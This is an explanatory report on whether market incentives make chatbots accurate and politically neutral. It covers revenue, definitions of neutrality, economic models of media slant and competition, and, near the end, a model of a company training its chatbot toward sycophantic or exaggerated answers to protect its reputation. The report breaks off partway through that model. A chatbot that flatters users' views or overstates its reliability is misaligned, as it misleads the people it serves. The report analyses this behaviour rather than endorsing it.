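# Commercial incentives and the accuracy and political neutrality of general-purpose chatbots

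## How chatbot makers earn money, and what accuracy and neutrality mean

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out written requests on almost any subject. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from a very large amount of text and writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. People use chatbots to write computer code and letters, to get medical guidance, and to ask political questions, such as whether a tax would work, what a candidate voted for, or whether immigration raises crime.

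The companies behind the best-known chatbots sell to people of every political view in many countries. Some writers argue that this gives the companies a business reason to keep answers accurate and even-handed, because a chatbot that misinforms people or leans toward one party will lose customers to a rival. The argument depends on who pays these companies and on what "accuracy" and "neutrality" mean, since people use both words in different ways.

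### Who pays for chatbots

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main Chinese developers. About 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The 100 million paying subscribers, on business and individual plans, were roughly one in twelve of those users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The two apps' figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

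OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Business customers supplied more than half of the revenue, helped by sales of coding tools (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Advertising is still a small source of revenue. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a yearly pace of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, a spike that may not last. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*), so advertisers supplied roughly 4 to 6 percent of it. That leaves consumer subscriptions for most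 of the rest.

Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the same quarter. Dina notes that the two totals are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

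Google's chatbot, by contrast, is part of a much larger advertising business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About half, $63.4 billion, came from "Google Search and other", which is mostly advertising, and $30.7 billion came from cloud computing.

A slanted political answer probably puts much less revenue directly at risk than one would expect from the number of users. A subscriber who dislikes an answer can cancel, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a firm that buys a coding tool may never see what the same model writes about abortion.

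### How an answer gets its content

A developer has several places at which it can shape what a chatbot writes, and they differ in how precisely it can do so.

The first influence is the training data. In its initial training, the model learns to predict text the developer has collected, and it picks up facts, errors and attitudes from that text. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, points to the heavy use of Reddit, whose users lean left, and of Wikipedia. A developer can choose its sources, but nobody reads and approves the billions of sentences in them.

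In preference training, which comes next, people or automated systems that stand in for them score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The raters' own views and the written guidelines they follow can both influence the model at this stage. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, observe that training data and raters often bias a model unintentionally, but that developers sometimes choose them to shape the output.

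The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can rewrite a line of it in minutes without retraining the model. Anthropic, for instance, has used it to steer Claude away from offering opinions on political questions.

Many chatbots also search the web and give the model the pages they find. This keeps answers current but does not necessarily change their political leaning. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, and found that the only outlets it cited were a handful of conservative ones. Its answers to two political quizzes were still left of center.

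Filters come last. They are separate programs that check a question or a draft answer and block or replace it. Existing filters mostly look for dangerous content, and Fisher and colleagues knew of none built specifically to detect political bias. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a refusal comes from a filter, training or the system prompt.

Most chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies. One screenshot of an offensive answer is therefore weak evidence of a general political lean. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, is an extreme case. When the Brookings researchers asked it each of 80 quiz questions three times, its replies varied on 42.5 percent of the questions.

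### Accuracy, and the difference between error and intent

In this report, a chatbot is accurate to the extent that its factual statements are correct and its confidence matches how often it is right. If it describes a hundred claims as "very likely", most of them should turn out true. A chatbot fails this test if it presents a shaky finding as settled or a settled finding as an open controversy.

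None of this depends on anyone's purpose. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a politician. The cause may be hallucination, meaning that the model presented a false statement as fact without anyone intending it, or steering, meaning that the developer deliberately moved answers toward some aim other than best answering the user's question. The user sees the same sentence either way, but the difference matters for the market argument. A developer has little reason to keep a hallucination and good reason to fix it if customers complain. For the market to correct steering, the loss of customers has to outweigh whatever the developer hoped to gain.

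An accurate chatbot can also have a political slant, meaning that its answers systematically favor one side of a dispute. It could answer every question about immigrants with a list of crimes that immigrants really committed. Each item would be true, but the answer would still mislead. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, makes this point in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He also rejects training a chatbot never to change anyone's political opinions, because it would have to hide good evidence whenever that evidence was likely to persuade.

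### Rival definitions of political neutrality

Political neutrality roughly means treating the sides of a contested question even-handedly, but there is little agreement beyond that. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still a position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They borrow the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and treat the practical options as approximations, each with its own drawbacks.

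The simplest way for a chatbot to stay neutral is to decline political questions. A chatbot that refuses all of them favors nobody in what it writes, and users easily understand what has happened. But they get no answer, which can do real harm when, for example, a member of a minority wants to know their legal rights. Refusal is also neutral only if the developer applies it evenly. If a chatbot criticizes one party's policy but declines to criticize the other's, its refusals create a slant.

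Another approach is to present all the reasonable views on an issue. One precedent is the US Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy altogether, and that critics of neutrality more generally warned of false equivalence, in which a fringe view gets the same time as a well-supported one. Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable, and people on different sides will disagree about that.

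A developer can instead follow expert consensus, reporting what specialists agree on and good statistics support, and noting where there is disagreement. The US government's rules for buying AI include something similar. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The memorandum lists them separately, which matters because an answer can satisfy one and fail the other. Expert consensus gives little help on questions of value, and people who distrust the experts will not accept their judgment.

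Neutrality can also be defined by how users perceive an answer. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and asked which way each answer leaned. Under this definition, an answer is neutral when both Republicans and Democrats see no slant in it. Of all the definitions, this is the closest to what a company selling to both groups would care about. But Hall concedes that people may perceive a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased.

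Stray proposed the most exact of the definitions, "maximum equal approval", in February 2025. On a controversial topic, the chatbot should give an answer that the same percentage of people on every side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray offers it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines political neutrality with a formula. Each answer gets an approval score from one side, s₁, and from the other, s₂, both between 0 and 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

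Averages from their survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues show why both halves of the rule matter. Answers that GPT wrote from the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals. Grok's ordinary answers scored almost evenly, at 0.60 and 0.61, but answers that gave each side one short paragraph scored higher with both groups, at 0.68 and 0.69. Grok's answers were therefore not neutral in this sense, despite the equal approval, because a better answer for everyone was available. A bare refusal would usually fail for the same reason.

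An obvious objection is that people can approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues tested only questions of value, such as carbon taxes, and not factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. They expect the rule to favor factual answers anyway, because each side will mark down the other's misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future experiments. They also suggest including a position when enough people hold it, however weak its arguments, which is a democratic standard rather than a scientific one.

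All of these definitions apply to one answer at a time. Fisher and colleagues point out that one can also assess a whole system, or all the systems in use. A company might give everyone the same answer regardless of their politics, or it might give each user a model that shares that user's bias. A market full of openly partisan chatbots could count as neutral overall because it offers variety, even if no single chatbot was balanced. Under the market argument, each widely sold chatbot will itself be fair, which is a stricter standard than variety.

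### One question answered five ways

An American might ask a chatbot whether the United States should deport more immigrants to reduce crime. The question is partly factual and partly about values. Most US research finds that immigrants go to prison at lower rates than people born in the country, though the evidence on immigrants without legal status is more limited. The value judgments include how much weight to give to a crime that a deportation would have prevented, or to a family that a deportation would split.

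A chatbot that declines to answer a question about crime rates makes no false statement and takes no side, but it also doesn't correct a user who is wrong about them.

When a chatbot presents both sides of a debate, its choice of arguments affects whether it can be both accurate and balanced. Supporters of deportation can argue that any crime by a person with no right to be in the country was avoidable, while opponents can argue that fear of deportation keeps victims from calling the police. Neither argument relies on a false claim about crime rates, so the chatbot can include both without sacrificing accuracy or balance. But if it writes, as the supporters' case, that immigrants commit more crime than citizens, it must either leave the claim uncorrected and misinform the user, or correct it and rebut only one side.

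An answer that follows expert consensus would open with the imprisonment figures, note the gap in the data, and not recommend a policy, since criminologists have no special authority on how to weigh families against law enforcement. This answer is the most accurate of the five, but many supporters of deportation would still read it as an argument against them. Hall suspects that a matter-of-fact tone may itself seem biased.

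A developer that wants an answer to look unslanted to both parties is tempted to soften it. "Studies disagree about immigrants and crime" might please more people than "most studies find lower rates". The first is not exactly false, because some studies do disagree, but it understates how far the American evidence points one way, so it is inaccurate about how certain the finding is.

Only a survey could show whether maximum equal approval would favor an answer that includes the imprisonment figures. The developer would write many versions and survey supporters and opponents of deportation about each. If supporters accept the figures as long as their own best argument appears beside them, the winning answer will be both accurate and fair. If enough supporters reject any answer that contains the figures, the winning answer may omit the figures.

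The factual answer also varies by country. In Denmark and Sweden, official statistics show higher crime rates among immigrants than among the native-born, so an answer that is accurate for Texas would mislead a reader in Copenhagen.

A company could defend any of the five answers as neutral, but they would not all please the same customers or inform them equally well. Showing that companies want to avoid offending people is therefore not enough to support the market argument. It also matters whether selling to everyone leads companies to produce answers that are accurate as well as balanced, and what can prevent this.

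## Why a politically mixed public might push chatbots toward balance

The best-known statement of the market argument is *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay that the British philosopher Dan Williams published on his blog, Conspicuous Cognition, in March 2026. It compares chatbots with social media, which moved influence away from experts and toward ordinary people. Williams expects chatbots to return some of that influence to experts, an effect he calls "technocratising".

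Williams's argument is partly commercial. In the central passage, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), AI companies hope for huge profits from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and Williams thinks partisan or false answers would get in the way. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation adds to the pressure to avoid such answers. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, Williams also relies on the companies wanting users from across the political spectrum.

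The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He distinguishes "converging" media, which give a population a more shared picture of the world, from "diverging" media, which split it. He counts chatbots as converging because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. His main example is the death of Renee Good, a driver whom a US immigration agent shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), Elon Musk claimed that Good had tried to run people over. When users asked Musk's own chatbot, Grok, it answered that she had not. Matthews reports similar answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

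Matthews attributes this agreement to the companies training their models in similar ways on very similar text. This technical cause would operate even if every customer voted for the same party, so the commercial argument needs separate support.

### What the commercial argument assumes

The commercial argument is roughly that a company wants customers from every political camp, and some customers leave when they notice answers slanted against them. Because the company gives everyone the same answer, it can't please one camp without annoying another. On this argument, a balanced answer loses the fewest customers, and it will usually be accurate too.

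ChatGPT's users must be politically mixed, but most of them pay nothing, and OpenAI earns more from businesses than from consumers. The customers who provide most of its revenue may therefore have different politics from its average user.

Vox treats business customers as a reason to expect accuracy, since law firms will not pay for a model that garbles case law. A company could build a model that is accurate for businesses and partisan for home users, but Vox doubts that this is practical, arguing that adding political bias tends to spoil a model's usefulness. Its evidence is thin. It cites Musk's experience with Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after a misguided update in July 2025. That episode shows that a crude change can go badly wrong, but a slight lean on abortion or taxes might not affect the same model's legal summaries.

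People may cancel over an answer that slants against them, but few complain about one that slants their way. A company therefore loses customers over a slant only when the people it disfavors see it, so the pressure toward balance depends heavily on everyone receiving the same answer. Personalization, in which the chatbot changes its answers for each user based on memory, settings or inferred traits, would let a company lean left for one customer and right for the next.

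Matthews is most concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to shift its answers toward what the user already believes or wants to hear. He suspects that the extreme cases, in which a chatbot supports delusions, involve a minority of users after very long conversations. He also expects the prospect of paying large sums to people harmed this way to push companies to train the behavior out. He says he isn't sure of either point.

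The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and that his strongest reason for believing it is his own heavy use of chatbots.

### One answer for three groups of users

A small example shows how a mixed public can affect a chatbot's answers, and the limits of that effect. Suppose political opinion on some question ranges from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, with users at −1, 0 and +1. The chatbot gives everyone the same answer, at some point x, and each user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between x and their own position. The company picks the x that minimizes average dissatisfaction.

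If 40 percent of users are on the left, 20 percent in the center and 40 percent on the right, average dissatisfaction is

0.4(x + 1)² + 0.2x² + 0.4(x − 1)² = x² + 0.8.

This is lowest at x = 0, so the company does best with a centrist answer, just as the market argument predicts.

If the shares are instead 60, 20 and 20 percent, average dissatisfaction becomes x² + 0.8x + 0.8, which is lowest at x = −0.4. The company has no political aims of its own in either case and moves left because its customers did. With squared distances, the best single answer is always the customers' average position, weighted by how much each customer matters to the company. If the 60–20–20 split describes paying subscribers and the 40–20–40 split describes all users, a company that cares only about subscriptions will still choose −0.4.

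This calculation does not depend on which answer is true. If the evidence on some question supports an answer at +0.5, the company still chooses 0 for the evenly split public, because users in the example want only agreement.

Real users presumably care about accuracy as well. Suppose they give equal weight to the answer's squared distance from their own view and its squared distance from the truth at +0.5. The best single answer is halfway between the users' average view and the truth, which is +0.25 for the evenly split public and +0.05 for the left-leaning one. Accuracy improves because users want it, and the political mix only affects which way their wish for agreement pulls the answer.

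Even with an evenly split public, a centrist answer keeps the most users only if people on both sides will tolerate it. Suppose instead that each user quits if the answer is more than 0.9 away from their own view. An answer at 0 then keeps only the 20 percent in the center, since everyone else is 1.0 away. An answer at −0.5 keeps the left and the center, 60 percent in all, so the company gains by taking a side even though the public is evenly split.

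If the chatbot can personalize its answers, the company no longer has an incentive to move toward the middle. It can give −1 to users on the left, 0 to those in the center and +1 to those on the right, and everyone is satisfied. When users also care about the truth, the personalized answers are −0.25, +0.25 and +0.75. These are more accurate than pure flattery, but the three groups still get different answers to the same question.

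### Why rivals may slant apart

The analysis so far has assumed a single company, but competition changes the result. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer published the standard model of competition between newspapers in *The Market for News* (2005). In their model, readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slant in itself. Newspapers get some information about an uncertain fact, choose how to slant their reports, and then set a price.

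In a model of newspaper competition, when all readers share the same bias, two rival papers slant toward it just as a single paper would, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, a single paper selling to all of them aims for the middle, while two competing papers move apart and end up further out than even their most partisan readers.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competing newspapers take opposite political sides to avoid competing on price. If both papers printed much the same thing, readers would buy the cheaper one, and each paper would keep undercutting the other. A paper that clearly belongs to one side has loyal readers and can charge them more. Mullainathan and Shleifer also find that a reader who takes both papers can compare them and get close to an unbiased account. They conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition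 as such. But most people who ask a chatbot a quick question do not then ask a rival chatbot, so they would miss the benefit of comparing the two.

The price motive is weaker for chatbots, since most people use them for free. Without it, two companies have more reason to keep their answers close together. In the 40–20–40 example, suppose two free chatbots each give one answer and users pick the nearer one. If both answer at 0, each gets half the users. If one moves slightly left, it gets only the 40 percent on the left, so it has no reason to move.

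Adding a third chatbot makes this arrangement unstable. With all three at 0, each has a third of the users. If one moves slightly to the left, it gets 40 percent, so its developer has a reason to move it.

This complicates one of Matthews's comparisons. He notes that American television had three main news networks for decades, and that with so few networks there was little to gain from being different, while dozens of channels would each have needed a distinct identity. But in the simple example, even three competitors are too many for all of them to stay in the middle. The networks did stay close together, so something else probably helped to keep them there. Matthews points to their heavy reliance on official sources, and the Fairness Doctrine was also in force.

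### What happened to newspapers and television

American newspapers offer better evidence for the market argument. For much of the nineteenth century, many were openly attached to a political party, and politicians helped to fund them. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) found that 11 percent of daily papers in American cities called themselves independent in 1870, and 62 percent did in 1920.

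They attribute the change mainly to scale and competition. Cheaper paper and faster presses let newspapers print far more copies, each at a low cost. In a town with 1,000 potential buyers, a Democratic paper that drives away the Republican half loses 500 sales, which a party's support might well make up for. In a city with 100,000 potential buyers, it loses 50,000 sales, more than any party is likely to make up for.

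A newspaper can call itself independent and still be slanted, so Gentzkow and colleagues also compared coverage of two corruption scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s. The Teapot Dome coverage contained much less bias and charged language.

Advertising also contributed to newspapers' independence from political parties. In *Newspapers and Parties*, Maria Petrova (2011) studied American papers in the 1880s and found more independent ones in places where advertising brought in more money. Rich places might have had independent papers for other reasons, so Petrova also used local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected advertising rates but had little to do with a paper's politics, and the result held. New papers were also more likely to start as independents where advertising paid well. Petrova found that political conditions mattered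 too.

Chatbots resemble those city newspapers in some ways. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so the developer has a strong incentive to spread the cost over as many customers as possible. But OpenAI still gets only a small part of its revenue from advertisers. Also, a newspaper advertiser in 1885 bought space on a page that every reader saw, whereas an advertiser today can buy access to particular people, who may each be reading a different answer.

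The pull toward the middle can reverse, as it did in television news. According to Vox, the three networks sought the broadest possible audience, which discouraged unusual opinions. Research that Matthews cites found that in the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of their newscasts. Cable then made it much cheaper to start a news channel, and Fox News and MSNBC built businesses on viewers whose politics the networks had served poorly. The public was politically mixed throughout, but after cable a company could make money from just one part of it.

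Costs can also differ between media in the same period. J. W. Brewer, commenting on Language Log, notes that American radio served minority interests better than television did, partly because some kinds of radio program were much cheaper to make. Chatbots may split in a similar way, because only very large companies can train the most capable models, while adapting an existing model costs far less. Gab and Truth Social already offer chatbots to a conservative audience.

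### Competition between companies that want influence

In all of these examples the companies want sales. More worryingly, they might want to influence what users do. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can protect users even then, if the companies' aims differ in the right way.

In their model a user must choose an action, such as a medical treatment, without knowing some fact about the world. The user's payoff from action a when the truth is y is u(a, y), a number between 0 and 1. Each of k companies has its own payoff from the user's choice, U₁(a, y) up to Uₖ(a, y). The theorem requires that some weighted combination of the companies' payoffs comes close to the user's. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that for every action and every possible truth

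|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the combination misses.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with drug companies that sponsor medical chatbots. Suppose three companies each sell one drug. Each company values the patient's health but also gets a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. None of the three chatbots is a trustworthy adviser. But the average of the three companies' payoffs is the patient's health plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks. The averaged bonus therefore favors none of the drugs, and the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0.

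The most relevant theorem concerns a user who tries all the chatbots and then sticks with the best one. It assumes the companies are in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its chatbot while the others left theirs alone. In any such equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is at least V* − 2ε, where V* is what the user would get from a chatbot built purely to serve them. If ε = 0.05, the expected payoff is at most 0.1 below V*.

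The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the user gets less than V* − 2ε. Any company could then switch to the ideal chatbot, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium, no company would gain from that switch, so the weighted combination of their payoffs is no higher under the ideal chatbot than it is now. That combination tracks the user's payoff to within ε, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off than with the ideal chatbot, which contradicts the assumption.

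The companies in this model earn no subscription fees and care only about what the user ends up doing, even if the user rejects them. So the theorem does not describe market discipline, in which companies lose customers or revenue when people see their product as inaccurate or slanted. The theorem matters most for companies that would give up revenue to gain influence.

In politics, the condition would hold if one company wanted to push users' votes left, another wanted to push them equally far right, and both also cared how well the vote turned out for the user, because the two biases would cancel. If every company leaned left, no weighted average of their goals would remove the lean. Two propagandists who wanted votes regardless of the facts would also fail the condition, because neither one's goal depends on the truth.

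Collina and colleagues tested how easily such combinations arise. They had a model score 1,000 moral scenarios under one set of instructions, representing the human user, and under 100 reworded versions, representing the companies. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75 percent. On opinion surveys, a combination of nine language models also matched individual Americans better than any one model did.

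These tests suggest that variety helps, but the rewordings were separate attempts at the same target, so their errors had a good chance of canceling out. Companies that train on much of the same text are likely to share errors, which would not cancel. The surveys also measured agreement with people's opinions, which is weak evidence of whether those opinions were well informed.

The model also requires users to work out which chatbot serves them best and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the equilibrium may be too hard for real companies to find. Voters rarely find out whether a chatbot's account of a tax plan was right, whereas patients can at least learn whether a treatment worked. The market for reputation has the same weakness.

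### When personalization helps and when it harms

The original theorem covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to users who want different things and conclude in favor of personalization.

An example close to the one they use illustrates their reasoning. Two companies know a fact that two users need. Company A gains 1 if user 1 acts on the fact, but gains 3 if user 2 stays uninformed and does nothing. Company B gains 1 if user 2 acts on the fact, but gains 3 if user 1 stays uninformed and does nothing. The companies could be partisan, each wanting its own voters informed but wanting even more for the other side's voters to stay home.

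If each company must treat all users alike, both may withhold a fact. Company A would gain 1 from user 1 by revealing it but lose 3 from user 2. Company B faces the same payoffs with the users reversed. Neither will reveal the fact alone, so neither user learns it. If the companies can personalize, A tells user 1 and B tells user 2, so both users learn it.

Collina and colleagues prove more generally that, with personalization, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned chatbot that had the information the companies share. The condition is similar to the earlier one, but it has to hold for each user separately. They compare this to an older result that firms compete for every customer individually when they can set a separate price for each. The protection also holds when new users with unusual preferences arrive, whereas one new user can ruin the outcome for existing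 users if companies must treat everyone alike.

A chatbot that treats everyone alike can still serve everyone well under a stricter condition. Each company's payoff must be roughly a weighted sum of its users' payoffs, with no negative weights, and one way of answering must be best for all users at once, such as disclosing everything the company knows. A company that earns its money from subscriptions might come close to this if people renew because the answers really helped them.

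Personalization helps users in the theorems, but it gave each camp its own version of events in the example with users at −1, 0 and +1. Both results are correct, because the users want different things. In the theorems, people want to act well given the facts, so a company competing for one user has to offer that user better information. In the example, people want an answer close to what they already think, so a company competes for them by supplying it.

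The survey test in the sequel shows how easily the first kind of user turns into the second. It treats demographic groups as the users and scores an answer for each group by the share of its members who would give that answer. By this measure, the best answer for a very conservative user is the one very conservative people most often give. Very conservative people were also consistently the hardest ideological group for combinations of existing models to match. A company that closed this gap would be improving its service by the test's measure, but it might also be pandering to users' politics, which is a form of sycophancy.

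### Few companies and an expert center

Competition can correct a slanted chatbot only if users have a better one to switch to. Jerusalem Demsas argues in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* that the choice is narrow. Only the largest companies and some governments can afford the computing power for a leading model. Their training data overlaps heavily, and a few thousand researchers, mostly from the same institutions, move between the same firms. Demsas sees this as a reason to expect chatbots to rebuild a shared sense of reality. But it also means that when one chatbot is wrong, its rivals may well be wrong in the same way, in which case a dissatisfied customer gains nothing by switching.

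Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) argue in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that biased answers become a worse problem if a few influential corporations dominate the market. They note that the European Union's main laws on AI and online platforms do not address how the market shapes these models, and they want competition policy to fill the gap. More competition could help users escape an error that chatbots share. But if chatbot users resemble Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers, it might also produce more openly partisan chatbots.

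Other critics question what counts as the center. In the location example it is the customers' average position, while in Williams's argument it is closer to expert opinion, which can be far from that average. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that the main chatbots all nudge people toward moderate, "expert-aligned" positions, but a position that is moderate among experts can be unpopular with the public.

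The television network CBS once treated the range of respectable opinion as if it were neutral ground. Matthews describes how in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. According to Hvylya, Williams concedes that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing diversity of opinion could be dangerous.

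Roper objects that the public has merely exchanged control by media owners for control by AI companies, which have no interest in holding the powerful to account. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) likewise stresses that governments and capital absorb each new medium, though it accepts that the public can sometimes use one for its own purposes.

Demsas also describes an experiment by her colleague Kelsey Piper, who put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek in several languages. The chatbots tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not hold them. If companies were adjusting the answers to suit their customers, the answers would probably change with the language. The experiment is not conclusive, since it covered only 15 questions and three models, which newer ones have since replaced. But it suggests that the text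 the models learned from influenced their politics more than their users did.

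## How reputation rewards accuracy, and where checking fails

A developer that never adjusts its chatbot's politics to suit customers may still work hard to get the facts right, because people stop paying for a product they have learned not to trust. This pressure is stronger when customers can find out that an answer was wrong.

Programmers can usually check a chatbot's work. If its code crashes or fails its tests, they see the failure within minutes and can give the same task to a rival chatbot. An insurance company can test a chatbot on a thousand old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, and a researcher can look up a citation. Many of these customers are businesses, which bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI has good reason to keep them satisfied.

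Someone who asks a chatbot whether a party's tax plan would widen the deficit rarely finds out whether the answer was right, because the plan may never pass, and if it does, recessions and interest rates will affect the deficit too. Checking also brings the user little benefit, since one vote almost never decides an election.

Few users seem to check chatbots' answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes some voters using chatbots to check what they hear elsewhere, which leaves them nothing to check the chatbot against.

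In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. People who notice an error may also blame the wrong company, since 42 percent said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained mistakes.

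### Why a source leans toward what its audience expects

A user who can't check an answer can still judge it by whether it sounds right. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) showed that this is a reasonable way to judge a source, because readers think their own beliefs are probably true and so expect a good source to agree with them most of the time. The paper also showed that this gives the source a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs.

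Suppose a reader thinks it 80 percent likely that a tax cut raised investment. A strong newspaper always finds and prints the truth, while a weak one reaches the right conclusion 90 percent of the time. The reader doesn't know which kind of paper they are reading and considers both equally likely.

The reader expects a strong paper to report a rise 80 percent of the time, while a weak paper that honestly prints its findings will report one 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A report of a rise therefore increases the reader's estimate of the probability that the paper is strong from 50 to 52 percent, and a report of no rise lowers it to 43 percent. A weak paper that finds no rise can protect its reputation by reporting one anyway.

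This changes if the reader later learns what happened. When the weak paper finds no rise, its finding is correct 69 percent of the time. The paper now does better to print that finding, because a reader who catches it in an error will know for certain that it is weak. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude more generally that bias is less severe when consumers get independent evidence about the truth, and that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it.

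Nobody in this model has a political aim, and readers don't enjoy agreement for its own sake, as they do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The resulting bias can still leave everyone worse off. If the theory applies to chatbots, the same company could be accurate about code, where evidence of whether an answer is right arrives quickly, but lean toward its users' expectations about politics, where such evidence may never come.

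### When users check only what surprises them

The newspaper in the example had only two possible reports, but many chatbot answers are closer to estimates, such as how much a tax cut raised investment. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi show that this difference reverses the incentive. They study a company that advertises how well its model does on one subject, such as graduate mathematics. A user asks about another subject, such as taxes, and doesn't know whether the model is equally good at it.

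The user starts with a view, which the company's model can infer from the conversation. The model also has noisy evidence, and its best estimate lies between the two. Cheng and Reshidi define precision as the fraction of the distance that the best estimate moves from the user's view toward the evidence. If the evidence is 10 points above the user's view, the best estimate is 8 points above that view at precision 0.8 and 5 points above it at precision 0.5. The company advertises a precision of β_H, but the model's precision on the user's topic, β_L, is lower.

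A more reliable model therefore gives bolder answers. A company that wants a weak model to pass for a strong one has a reason to make the model's answers bolder than its reliability justifies, which is the opposite of flattering the user.

The company decides in advance, through training, how the model turns its best estimate into an answer. Let T be the distance of the best estimate from the user's view, and r(T) the distance of the answer from that view. The answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's view than the best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. The user checks the answer with probability α, which may depend on how surprising the answer is. A check reveals the truth. The user then updates their belief that the model is as good as advertised, and the company wants that belief to be as strong as possible.

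Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company does best by minimizing a loss with three parts:

D(Q‖P) + D₀ · E[α] + (1/2v) · E[α · (r(T) − T)²]

Here E stands for an average over the model's answers.

- The first part measures how far the spread of the model's answers, Q, differs from the spread that a model as good as advertised would produce, P. It matters even if nobody checks, because answers that are too timid count as evidence of a weak model.
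- The second part is the cost of being checked at all. Even an honest answer from the weaker model tends to land further from the truth than the advertised model's answer would.
- The third part is the extra cost of distortion. Moving an answer away from the best estimate tends to move it further from the truth, which makes a check more damaging. The number v is the uncertainty that would remain after an answer from the advertised model, so distortion costs more when the company has advertised very high precision.

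D₀ is the average reputational cost of one check of a truthful answer:

D₀ = ½(R − 1 − ln R), where R = (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H).

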